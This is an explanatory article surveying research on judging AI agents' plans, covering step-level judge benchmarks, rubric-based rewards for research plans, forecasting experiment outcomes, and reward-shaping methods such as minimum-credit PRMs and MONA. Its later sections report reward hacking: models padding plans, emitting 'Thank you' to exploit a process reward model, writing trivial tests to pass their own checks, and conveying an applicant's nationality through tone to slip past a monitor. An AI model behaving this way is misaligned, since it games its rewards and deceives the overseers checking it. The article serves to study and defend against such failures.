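| Gemini 3 Flash, with extended reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
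| GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, with extended reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |

According to the benchmark's statistics, about 63% of steps are correct, so a judge that approved every step would score about 63% in the first column. The Qwen model, the best open model tested, scores only slightly higher. Locating the first error is harder, especially in long runs. Accuracy on this task fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs.

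Fan and colleagues found that the Gemini and Qwen models both approved too many steps. Exploratory steps were the hardest for them to judge, and they often labelled these as correct. Models also confuse exploration with error. For example, if an agent searches again after finding nothing, that search might be a reasonable attempt, a pointless repeat or a necessary part of being thorough. Fan and colleagues point out that the value of exploring often becomes clear only later.

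The same difficulty arises with a plan. Suppose the overnight plan began with "ask the engineer who set up the old server whether any other program changes the records". The answer may well be no, in which case the step will have achieved nothing. The overseer should still approve the step, because a yes would change the plan.

Step labels can be useful despite these errors. Fan and colleagues had an agent attempt difficult research questions eight times each, and used a DeepSeek model to pick one attempt per question. The model picked a correct attempt 56.6% of the time when it judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 64.2% when it also used its own step labels to choose among the attempts it had judged successful. But the reported percentages all fit a set of 53 questions, and if there were 53, the gain was four questions.

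Training on the human labels seems to help more. Training a model on 800 of the runs raised its accuracy on the steps of the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. But the benchmark has five runs of each task, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same tasks in training.

### Choosing between two attempts

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two attempts at the same task. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs in four families: planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and tasks for which the agent's tools are irrelevant or missing. About 70% of the attempts come from ordinary agent runs. The rest contain inserted faults, such as a dropped budget limit or a claim to have used a tool that the agent never called. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, except reward models that score one attempt at a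 time.

The attempts are full trajectories, including what the agent did and what its tools returned, so the benchmark measures how well a judge can assess planning after the fact. For example, the judge can see that a search failed, whereas the overseer of a plan has to predict that failure before the plan is carried out.

Qwen-Plus, a general model, had the highest average across the benchmark's seven categories, at 69.96%. A reward model with 70 billion parameters averaged 69.21%. No model was best in every category. GPT-5 had the highest score on refusing unsafe requests, 84.80%, and scored 83.85% on easy planning tasks with a single user request. On hard planning tasks with several rounds of requests, it scored only 45.82%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while Qwen-Plus scored 68.77%.

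The hard multi-turn set contains only 73 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. GPT-5's result is consistent with guessing and doesn't show that it prefers bad plans. The gap between GPT-5 and Qwen-Plus is probably too large to be due to chance.

The labels also call for caution because they come mainly from models. Three model judges scored each attempt from 1 to 5, a further review dealt with large disagreements, and another model comparison had to confirm each pair. A judge being tested may therefore score low because its choices differ from those of the labelling models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Two people also checked 291 of the pairs. They agreed with each other well, though less on planning than on the other families. Wang, Hu and colleagues don't report how often these two people agreed with the models' labels.

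Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), but it dropped sharply above 32,000 tokens, where several judges did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that had to read two attempts at once. Inputs over 32,000 tokens must be rare in the benchmark, since even the hard multi-turn attempts average about 6,500 tokens each. A written plan is usually much shorter than the record of its execution, so this weakness matters more for monitoring an agent at work than for reviewing its plan.

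Wang, Hu and colleagues also describe several recurring mistakes, without saying how common they are:

- **Missing a change in the request.** Judges sometimes rewarded an agent for completing the original plan after the user had changed the requirements. If the company decided halfway through planning that the shop had to stay open, such a judge might still prefer a well-executed overnight plan.
- **Rewarding needless work.** When a task required no tools, judges often preferred an agent that used one anyway over an agent that simply gave the answer. Training with such a judge would teach an agent to pad its work.
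- **Rewarding pointless retries.** Some judges gave credit for repeating a failed action without changing anything.
- **Overlooking a bad ending.** After a long series of helpful steps, judges often failed to penalise a final unsafe one. The no-backup plan has a similar shape, with three sensible steps before it wipes the old server.

An imperfect judge can still be useful for choosing between attempts. In a separate test of tool use, an agent made four attempts at each task. Picking one at random gave a score of 49.3, using Qwen-Plus as the judge gave 55.1, and always picking the best attempt would have given 61.5. Qwen-Plus therefore achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice.

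### Grading the same plans again

A model judge may also give different verdicts when it grades the same plan more than once. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini grade the same set of plans three times. GPT-5.4 had written the plans for problems from PlanBench, a benchmark of classical planning tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering goods. Across the three gradings, the share of plans accepted varied by 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the type of problem.

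Ten points is five plans in a set of 50, but more than five verdicts may have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. A developer who graded each set once could easily mistake this variation for an improvement in the planner. On three of the four problem types, the variation disappeared when GPT-5.4 used a formal planner and the judge accepted every plan, so the unstable verdicts may come mostly from plans that are harder to assess.

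This judge compared each plan with a reference answer, but a reference answer can omit valid solutions or assume one interpretation of the question. La Malfa and colleagues found calendar problems in another benchmark, Google Natural Plan, that have several valid solutions but only one labelled answer. The reference answers to its travel problems count a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 counted it only in the departure city, so its plans got lower marks.

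For PlanBench, a developer can avoid all of this by running a plan validator. When no formal model exists, they can at least grade every plan several times and send those with inconsistent verdicts to a person. But repetition doesn't help when a judge makes the same mistake every time. In Mohammadi's experiment, a judge that took a majority vote of three verdicts missed 42 cases where the reply to the customer contained an invented promise. In 32 of those, none of the three verdicts had flagged the run.

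### Models that criticise their own plans

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-Critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati examined whether a language model can find the faults in a plan it wrote. La Malfa and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that language models without other tools are unreliable at reasoning about their planning decisions. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can help when combined with outside checks, such as a plan validator.

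These papers are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about what models can do. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the PlanBench problems without outside help. A model that can solve a problem is better able to notice that a plan for it is wrong. La Malfa and colleagues warn about judges that can't solve the task themselves and so can't tell whether a solution is correct.

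Criticism can also do harm. Sun and colleagues found that revision was very effective for complete plans, but helped less when a model only had to choose its next few actions, and could lead it to change a choice that was already right. An overseer can test for this by asking for criticism of both sound and faulty plans and counting how many of the sound ones revision makes worse.

Shared blind spots remain a problem even with better models. If a planner leaves out the backup because it didn't account for the risk that copying might damage the records, it may well miss the same risk when it reviews the plan. A different model or a person is more likely to catch it.

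### Results from newer models

*Socratic-PRMBench* tested models from 2025 and earlier, so its figures for general models are out of date. The other two benchmarks include models from late 2025 and early 2026, but several generations have come out since. Plan-RewardBench scores for these newer models don't appear to have been published, so it's unclear whether the weakness on hard multi-turn planning persists.

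Some newer evidence suggests that judges still struggle to locate faults. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), several models had to pick the step where an agent's run went wrong. The two models that agreed most often, GPT-5.5 and the older o3, picked the same step in only 21 of 57 runs, while two human annotators agreed more often, in 15 of 30. People aren't a perfect standard either, and even experts can misjudge research ideas.

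*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems to report the only later result on AgentProcessBench. The paper trains small Qwen3 models by rewarding them only for their final judgement of an attempt. This raised their accuracy at finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, which doesn't change the benchmark's main findings. The gains were smaller than in mathematics, where judging an answer usually means checking every step. An agent's run can fail because of an action it never took, and then there may be no faulty step for the judge to find.

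## Judging research plans before the experiments are run

A research plan sets out how to learn something that nobody knows yet, so an overseer has less past experience to draw on than with a database move, which many companies have done before. Nobody can write a formal model that predicts the result, and carrying out the plan to see whether it works may take months. The overseer also has no list of what the plan must contain, and the lack of such a list is what made the missing backup easy to overlook in the database example.

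If someone has already solved a problem, the list can come from the published paper. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* to train a model to write research plans without running any of them.

### Taking the requirements from a finished paper

Their procedure turns each paper into a training exercise:

1. A language model reads the paper and writes up to three research goals, each describing a problem as the researchers first faced it. For each goal it also writes 15 requirements for a good plan and a short reference solution.
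2. A second model cuts the requirements to the ten best and keeps one goal per paper. The ten requirements are the rubric.
3. The planner, which is the model in training, sees only the goal and writes a plan.
4. The grader is a frozen copy of the planner from before training. It sees the plan, the rubric and the reference solution. For each requirement, it lists any of seven general guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violates. The guidelines cover completeness, specific detail, overlooked flaws, justification, cost, ethics and consistency with the rest of the plan.
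5. A requirement counts as satisfied only if the grader lists no violations. The reward is the share of requirements satisfied.

The grader is no more capable than the planner was at the start, but its task is easier because it checks the plan against a list that the planner has to work out for itself.

One of the goals concerns the documentation that language models read before using a software tool. People wrote it for other people, and it is often incomplete or wrong. The goal is an automatic system that improves the documentation by learning from models' attempts to use the tools. Suppose a planner proposes the following:

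A model calls each tool with many inputs, alone and in combination. It reads the results and error messages, then rewrites the documentation. It repeats this every night, and stops working on a tool when its score on a set of practice tasks no longer improves. The method will work with any language model.

A grader might reach these verdicts on the ten requirements, which are shortened here:

| | Requirement | Verdict |
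|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs no human work | Satisfied |
| 2 | Updates the documentation repeatedly, using feedback from tool calls | Satisfied |
| 3 | Deals with inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate documentation | Satisfied |
| 4 | Scales to many tools at reasonable cost | Satisfied |
| 5 | Keeps the documentation accurate as tools change | Overlooked flaw: nothing restarts the work once it has stopped |
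| 6 | Learns by trial and error, as people do | Satisfied |
| 7 | Explores a wide variety of uses | Not specific: the model may keep trying similar inputs |
| 8 | Decides when to stop by comparing successive versions of the documentation | Not met: the plan uses practice tasks |
| 9 | Handles complex inputs, combinations and errors | Satisfied |
| 10 | Works with different language models | Not specific: the plan only asserts this |

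The plan satisfies six of the ten requirements, so it scores 0.6. The fifth verdict is useful to an overseer because it identifies an omission that is easy to miss when reading the plan. The eighth is less fair, because practice tasks are a sensible way to decide when to stop, but the rubric requires a different method, presumably because the original researchers used it. A rubric based on one solution can penalise other good solutions, just as a reference breakdown can.

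Goel and colleagues also trained a smaller model to imitate the reference solutions. The share of requirements it satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, because it picked up the style of the solutions and began to ignore even explicit requirements. Training the same model with rubric rewards raised the share to 29.7%. The reference solutions described research that had succeeded, but they satisfied only 24.1% of the requirements because the model that summarised the papers left out important details. A plan can therefore score low because it is badly described, even if its method would work.

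### What 225 hours of expert reading found

To test the main model, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning experts. For each of 100 goals, three experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the original model. They had 45 minutes for each comparison, for a total of 225 hours.

The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose it for 31 goals and the original model's plan for two. The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The experts also considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan, so on average they didn't consider one or two of the ten items per goal necessary.

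The improvement was uneven:

| Which plan... | Trained model's plan chosen |
|---|---|
| Better meets the requirements in the goal? | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Investigates the question more thoroughly? | 72.5% |
| Is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. The experts rated usefulness for an average graduate student, who might well have preferred a simpler plan that they could finish. The 73.4% figure for better results is a forecast, because nobody carried out the plans.

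The expert study covered only machine learning. For medical goals, rubric scores improved, but model judges comparing whole plans disagreed about whether the plans were better. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the trained model's plan 69.1% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 28.5% of the time.

### Why the plans grew longer

In early experiments, training made the plans much longer. A long plan is more likely to mention something that satisfies each requirement, and the rubric rarely penalises extra steps. Model judges also tend to favour longer answers.

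Goel and colleagues therefore set a limit of 750 words for the plan, while letting the model reason for as long as it liked beforehand. The full reward is

$$R = \frac{\text{requirements satisfied}}{\text{total requirements}} - \mathbb{1}[\text{format broken}],$$

where the last term is 1 if the plan exceeds the limit or lacks the required markers, and 0 otherwise. If the documentation plan ran to 800 words, its reward would fall from 0.6 to −0.4, which is worse than the 0 for a short plan that satisfies nothing.

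The 750-word limit doesn't cap the number of steps, and a model can fit many experiments into that space. The low feasibility score suggests that this happened. Expert readers don't fully correct for length either. When experts in *Ideation Arena* (2026) compared research proposals from AI systems with similar ratings, they chose the longer one 52.8 to 58.7% of the time.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a more serious case outside planning. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a grader with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including particular content, so the model learned to write longer answers with more claims.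 Better graders reduced the problem but couldn't remove it, because the rubric left out important ways an answer can be bad. For research plans, an obvious addition to the rubric would be a requirement that every experiment be capable of changing the conclusion.

Goel and colleagues also found signs that the planner was overfitting to its training grader. They had Claude Sonnet 4, which was not used to compute the rewards, grade the plans as training went on. Both graders' scores rose at first. After about 120 training steps, the training grader's scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer kept up. On cost and effort, the training grader's scores rose while Claude's fell. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the weaker grader. For the expert study, Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

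Keeping a second grading model out of training is an easy precaution, but the choice of model matters. In comparisons of whole plans, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the majority of experts only 50.0% of the time, while GPT-5 agreed 75.3% of the time. However, a judge that always picked the trained model's plan would also have agreed with the majority on most goals.

Scores from people and models also aren't interchangeable. When the experts considered a requirement satisfied, the individual model judges agreed only 22 to 49% of the time. The experts tended to count a requirement as satisfied if the plan addressed it at all, while the models had to look for violations. An overseer can use rubric scores to compare plans scored by the same grader, but a score of 0.6 doesn't indicate the same quality from every grader.

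### Criteria that repeat the question

The first five requirements for the documentation system add little to the goal, which already asks for a "fully automated" system that scales to many tools, learns from feedback, fixes bad documentation and keeps up with changes. A planner could write "our fully automated, scalable framework will use feedback to keep the documentation complete and up to date". If the grader accepts promises, that sentence earns 0.5 even though it contains no plan, and training would then reward the model for paraphrasing the goal.

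Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, call this criterion leakage. They had a language model judge whether each criterion in a dataset could be inferred from its question alone:

| Dataset | Criteria leaked |
|---|---|
| PaperGym | 3.7% |
| HealthBench | 11.9% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.4% |
| ResearchQA | 19.2% |
| Goel and colleagues, machine learning | 31.3% |
| Goel and colleagues, preprints from eight subjects | 34.1% |

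PaperGym reduces leakage by drawing the question from a paper's research goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. A model then proposes criteria, some from the question alone and some from both the question and the answer, and keeps the ten most important. About a third of the final criteria concern the experiments, such as the choice of comparisons and measurements. According to Wang, Lu and colleagues, the criteria for individual problems in the earlier datasets dealt almost entirely with the method.

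The leaked criteria still have some value, because a plan should meet the requirements in the request, and Sun and colleagues found that breaking an explicit constraint was GPT-5's most common planning fault. The grader used by Goel and colleagues also shouldn't accept an empty promise, because one of its guidelines requires specific detail. But this protection depends on a fairly weak grader applying that guideline strictly thousands of times, when the planner benefits each time the grader fails to do so.

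Removing leakage can also make a rubric less fair. A criterion that nobody could infer from the question may be a subtle requirement of any good plan, or just a choice the original researchers happened to make. The rule about comparing successive versions of the documentation looks like the second kind. Wang, Lu and colleagues got their best results by combining criteria from the question with criteria that drew on the answer. On their test of innovative methods, a small model scored 14.2 after training with the combined criteria, 13.2 with only the first kind and 12.3 with only the second.

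They also compared PaperGym with RubricHub Science by training the same small model on each. A model judge picked the PaperGym version's plan as the best of three 58.1% of the time, the RubricHub version's 28.2% and the untrained model's 13.7%. The datasets differ in other ways, so it's unclear how much of this advantage comes from lower leakage.

Both projects need a finished paper for every rubric. The trained planner can write plans for unsolved problems, but the overseer must again judge those plans without a rubric.

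### What happened when researchers ran the ideas

All these scores are people's or models' opinions of plans. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how reliable such opinions are. It used research ideas about new ways of prompting language models, taken from an earlier study in which experts had rated proposals by people and by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

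Forty-three researchers chose their preferred topics, and each received an idea picked at random from one of those topics, without knowing who or what had written it. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI system 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper on the results. Expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then rated the finished projects from 1 to 10.

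| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI system's ideas looked clearly better than the human ideas on every measure before the experiments, but averaged lower on every measure afterwards.

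Scores may have fallen partly because the second group of reviewers applied stricter standards. The first group often assumed that a method would work. One reviewer wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". The second group could see the results, and they also criticised weak comparisons, unusual metrics and high computing costs, which the first group had rarely considered. But they judged the human ideas by the same standards, and the overall score for those ideas fell by 0.63 points, compared with 1.98 for the AI ideas. If the stricter standards lowered the AI ideas' scores more, it was probably because those ideas had more weaknesses that the first group had missed.

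The people carrying out the ideas could also have affected the results. Those with human ideas worked longer, averaging 113 hours compared with 94, but those with AI ideas reported knowing their topics better. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

The researchers could change the details of an experiment but not the proposed method, and they made about three changes per idea in both groups. In six AI ideas, they replaced expensive human evaluations with automatic ones. One of these ideas had impressed its first reviewers partly because native speakers of several languages would judge the output, but planning an evaluation that nobody can afford is a failure of solvability. When Si and colleagues left these six ideas out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

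The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell 1.83 points more than the human ideas' did, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The final gap between the groups is less certain. It is statistically significant for effectiveness if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence. If each of the 43 ideas counts once, the gap isn't significant on any measure. The study therefore shows that early reviewers overrated the AI ideas, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

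In most cases, the scores given before the experiments correlated only weakly with those given after. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. The early ratings would therefore have given an overseer little help in picking the best projects to fund.

This is a reason to be cautious about the finding that experts expected better results from the trained planner's plans in 73.4% of comparisons. Novelty probably mattered less to these experts than to the reviewers of free proposals, because the plans were for fixed goals. But the experts were still predicting the results of experiments from descriptions.

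Model judges can make a similar mistake. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) gave a judge 26 pairs, each containing an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and access to other papers didn't prevent this. Researchers can claim anything for an untested idea, but they usually have to give up some of their claims once they run the experiments.

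Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in 2024, and current models may well propose better ideas. But they can probably also write more persuasive proposals, so the gap between ratings and results may not shrink.

### Forecasting the result directly

An overseer can also ask for a prediction that someone can check later, instead of a general rating. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI papers. The task was to predict which method in each pair had done better on most of their shared benchmarks.

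Without special training, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, about the same as chance. After it was trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given summaries of related papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Each new pair included at least one method published after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model couldn't just recall the result.

Experts did about as well as the untrained model. On 45 pairs about language models, the majority vote of five researchers was right on 22 (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). The system's lead is only seven pairs, so it could partly be luck. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each prediction.

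The system was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas from the execution study, whose results could not have leaked. This is encouraging but uncertain, because the pairs came from only 35 ideas. It is still better evidence than a high rating from a judge whose ratings nobody has compared with results.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. The study used 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model picked the better method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. However, the main test used ideas from the same years as the training data, so the model could have learned which kinds of method were winning at the time. The pairs also left out near ties, which are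 common when an overseer chooses between good plans.

The most accurate versions of both systems give a verdict without a reason. Wen and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning brought its accuracy back down to 48%. Mule and colleagues reached 71.35% by starting with examples of sound reasoning and then rewarding correct predictions. An overseer might accept the lower accuracy to get an explanation, since it can show how to fix the plan.

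### Past results help more than harder thinking

Choosing between two published methods is different from deciding which experiment to run next. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the second task with 2,653 real experiments from nine AI research projects. Each experiment changed a standard setup, such as its learning rate or model design, and measured the effect. Claude Opus 5 had to predict the gain from changes it hadn't seen.

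Spearman correlation was the measure of how well the predictions ranked the experiments. It is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 if the predictions are no better than random.

| Prediction method | Records from the same project (5 projects) | Records from other projects only (5 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Average of the most similar past experiments | 0.56 | 0.36 |
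| Ridge regression, a simple statistical model | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The columns cover different sets of projects, so only the figures within a column are comparable.

An example shows why the simple methods failed on new projects. Muon is an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training. Variants of it had mostly helped in other projects, so averaging similar experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018 in a project called Nanochat. The change instead made the result worse by 0.036, because Nanochat already used Muon. Claude predicted that the result would be worse by 0.035, even without records.

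On one project, Wang, Liu and colleagues compared 13 language models. The weakest model, when given records of past experiments, ranked new experiments better than the strongest model did without those records. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. An overseer who wants better forecasts should start by giving the judge the results of earlier experiments, including the failures that papers tend to leave out.

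Better predictions also led to better choices. When the model could run only three of 16 experiments, having records from the same project reduced the gain it lost from missing the best one by an average of 58%. But each of these experiments changed a fixed setup and produced a single number. A plan for a new line of research rarely has such close precedents.

### Knowing which results are predictable

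In the natural sciences, forecasts are less accurate. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some were multiple choice, and others required a number or an explanation. Language models answered 14 to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer models may do better.

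The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own forecasts to trust. Both rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, so the confidence of these models was no reason to trust a forecast more. An expert's confident forecast can be worth acting on even if that expert is usually wrong.

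Economics is a closer match to the overseer's task, because economists often publish a detailed plan before they collect or analyse their data. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models read such plans and predict the size of each effect. The results came out after the models' knowledge cutoff. The forecasts were substantially better than predicting no effect or the average effect from other papers. They covered 3,068 effects from only 39 papers, and effects from the same paper tend to have a lot in common, so they provide less evidence than 3,068 independent effects would.

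Before relying on a forecaster, an overseer should test it on past plans whose results it hasn't seen, and compare it with simple baselines like these or with a rule that rejects every plan.

### Choosing a set of plans

Forecasts help an overseer choose among plans, but the plans may all be similar. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine language models summaries of a few related papers and had them propose a new study. They compared the proposals with 11,683 published papers that had built on similar work. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas.

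The task probably encouraged this, since a model asked to find a gap across several papers will naturally try to combine them. But research agents often work this way. Each proposal may look reasonable and score well even though the set leaves out studies that would test an assumption, explain a failure or build a better measurement. An overseer who can fund ten projects should compare the plans with each other as well as with the criteria. If nine of the chosen plans already combine two methods, a lower-scoring plan of a different kind may be a better tenth choice than another combination.

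## Training on approval and holding agents to approved plans

An overseer can use the verdict on a plan as permission to carry it out or as a reward for the model that wrote it. A mistaken verdict affects only that plan if it is used as permission, but it also affects later plans if it is used as a reward, because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

### How a planner learns to please its judge

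In reinforcement learning, a planner writes many plans, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the judge slightly overrates plans that open with a paragraph about caution, and 1% of the planner's plans do. If each round of training doubles the odds of such an opening, about 91% of plans will have one after ten rounds. The planner doesn't have to intend this or know how the judge works. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it.

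Scoring every step gives the planner more chances to exploit the judge's errors, and the damage depends on how the developer combines the scores. The usual method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that this can teach a model to think about problems without solving them. In one example, a model answers a maths question in nine steps. The first three set out the approach and get good scores from a process reward model (PRM), while the other six do the calculation and contain mistakes. Summing the scores made the introductory steps more likely and the mistaken ones less likely, so the model could raise its score by leaving out the calculation.

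Their remedy is to credit a step with the lowest score from that point on. If $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ are the scores and $w$ is the worst step, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Here is a bad draft of the database move, with invented scores between −1 and 1:

| Step | Judge's score | Credit by sum | Credit by minimum |
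|---|---|---|---|
| Consider what the company needs | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Think about the risks of the move | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Copy all records to the new server | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Wipe the old server without checking the copy | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Tell the staff that the move is finished | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Training normally subtracts a baseline from these credits. Without one, steps with positive credit become more likely and steps with negative credit become less likely. Using the sum therefore makes the two opening remarks more likely, even though they don't advance the task. Using the minimum makes every step that led up to the mistake less likely, including the remarks.

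The minimum also removes the reward for padding, but it has a gap of its own:

| Draft | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The bad draft above | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| A sound plan with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| One opening remark and no work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ten opening remarks and no work | 6.0 | 0.6 |

Ten remarks now score no higher than one remark, but a single remark still scores higher than the sound plan, because a plan that does no work has no weak steps.

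When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on summed process reward model (PRM) scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Training on the minimum score instead raised the average to 49.3, about the same as training on known answers, in roughly a third of the steps. But around step 270, this model began to hack its rewards too. In such cases, models wrote replies like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so it scores such a reply as a harmless first step, without detecting that nothing follows.

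Supplying known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. The nearest equivalent for plans would be to have experts judge one plan in ten as a whole, including what it leaves out. Their judgments would be less reliable than known answers, but they would at least reject a response such as "Thank you" given in place of a plan.

### When no step reward helps

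Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, had even less success with step rewards. They trained three models, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on long chains of deduction. In one set of puzzles, the model had to work out the price of a dish from price comparisons. Half of the puzzles lacked a necessary fact, so the right answer was "Unknown". When the researchers rewarded only final answers, all three models learned to answer "Unknown" to every puzzle.

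Liu and colleagues report that none of their methods for rewarding individual reasoning steps helped on either set of puzzles, for any of the models, though they give no figures. They divided the reasoning by sentence, by line and by explicit tags. They tried rewarding the steps separately from the answer and mixing the two rewards. They scored steps with a model judge, with a rule that checked intermediate values, and with a measure of the model's uncertainty.

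The rule failed even though a check of intermediate values should make fewer mistakes than a model judge, so an inaccurate judge is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers found it extremely hard to design a suitable reward for each step, and any plausible design worked for only one kind of puzzle. Cheng and colleagues had the advantage of a PRM trained on the large set of human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected.

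Adding a correct worked solution to every group of attempts did help, because training then always had a good example to compare with the bad ones. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then got 99.3% of the price puzzles right, up from 50%. But for most plans, nobody has a worked solution known to be correct.

### MONA rewards foresight instead of results

Accurate step scores can still produce bad plans, because a planner can learn to use one step to make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ to maximise

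$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Bigr],$$

where $r$ is the reward for each step, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ controls how much later rewards count. MONA replaces this with

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The training is short-sighted because later rewards are never credited to earlier steps, so any foresight comes from the overseer's estimate.

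Training on results rarely rewards the backup in the database move, because most moves succeed without one. Under MONA, an overseer who understands backups rewards that step immediately, whatever happens later. But this works only if the overseer thinks of backups.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same step rewards for both.

In a programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any code would pass, for example by giving them all the same correct output. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't written. The model trained with MONA got a lower reward but wrote better code.

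In a loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that conveyed nationality through tone, which the monitor did not detect. The model described a Welsh applicant who earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an otherwise identical English applicant as having "very little disposable income". The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its score.

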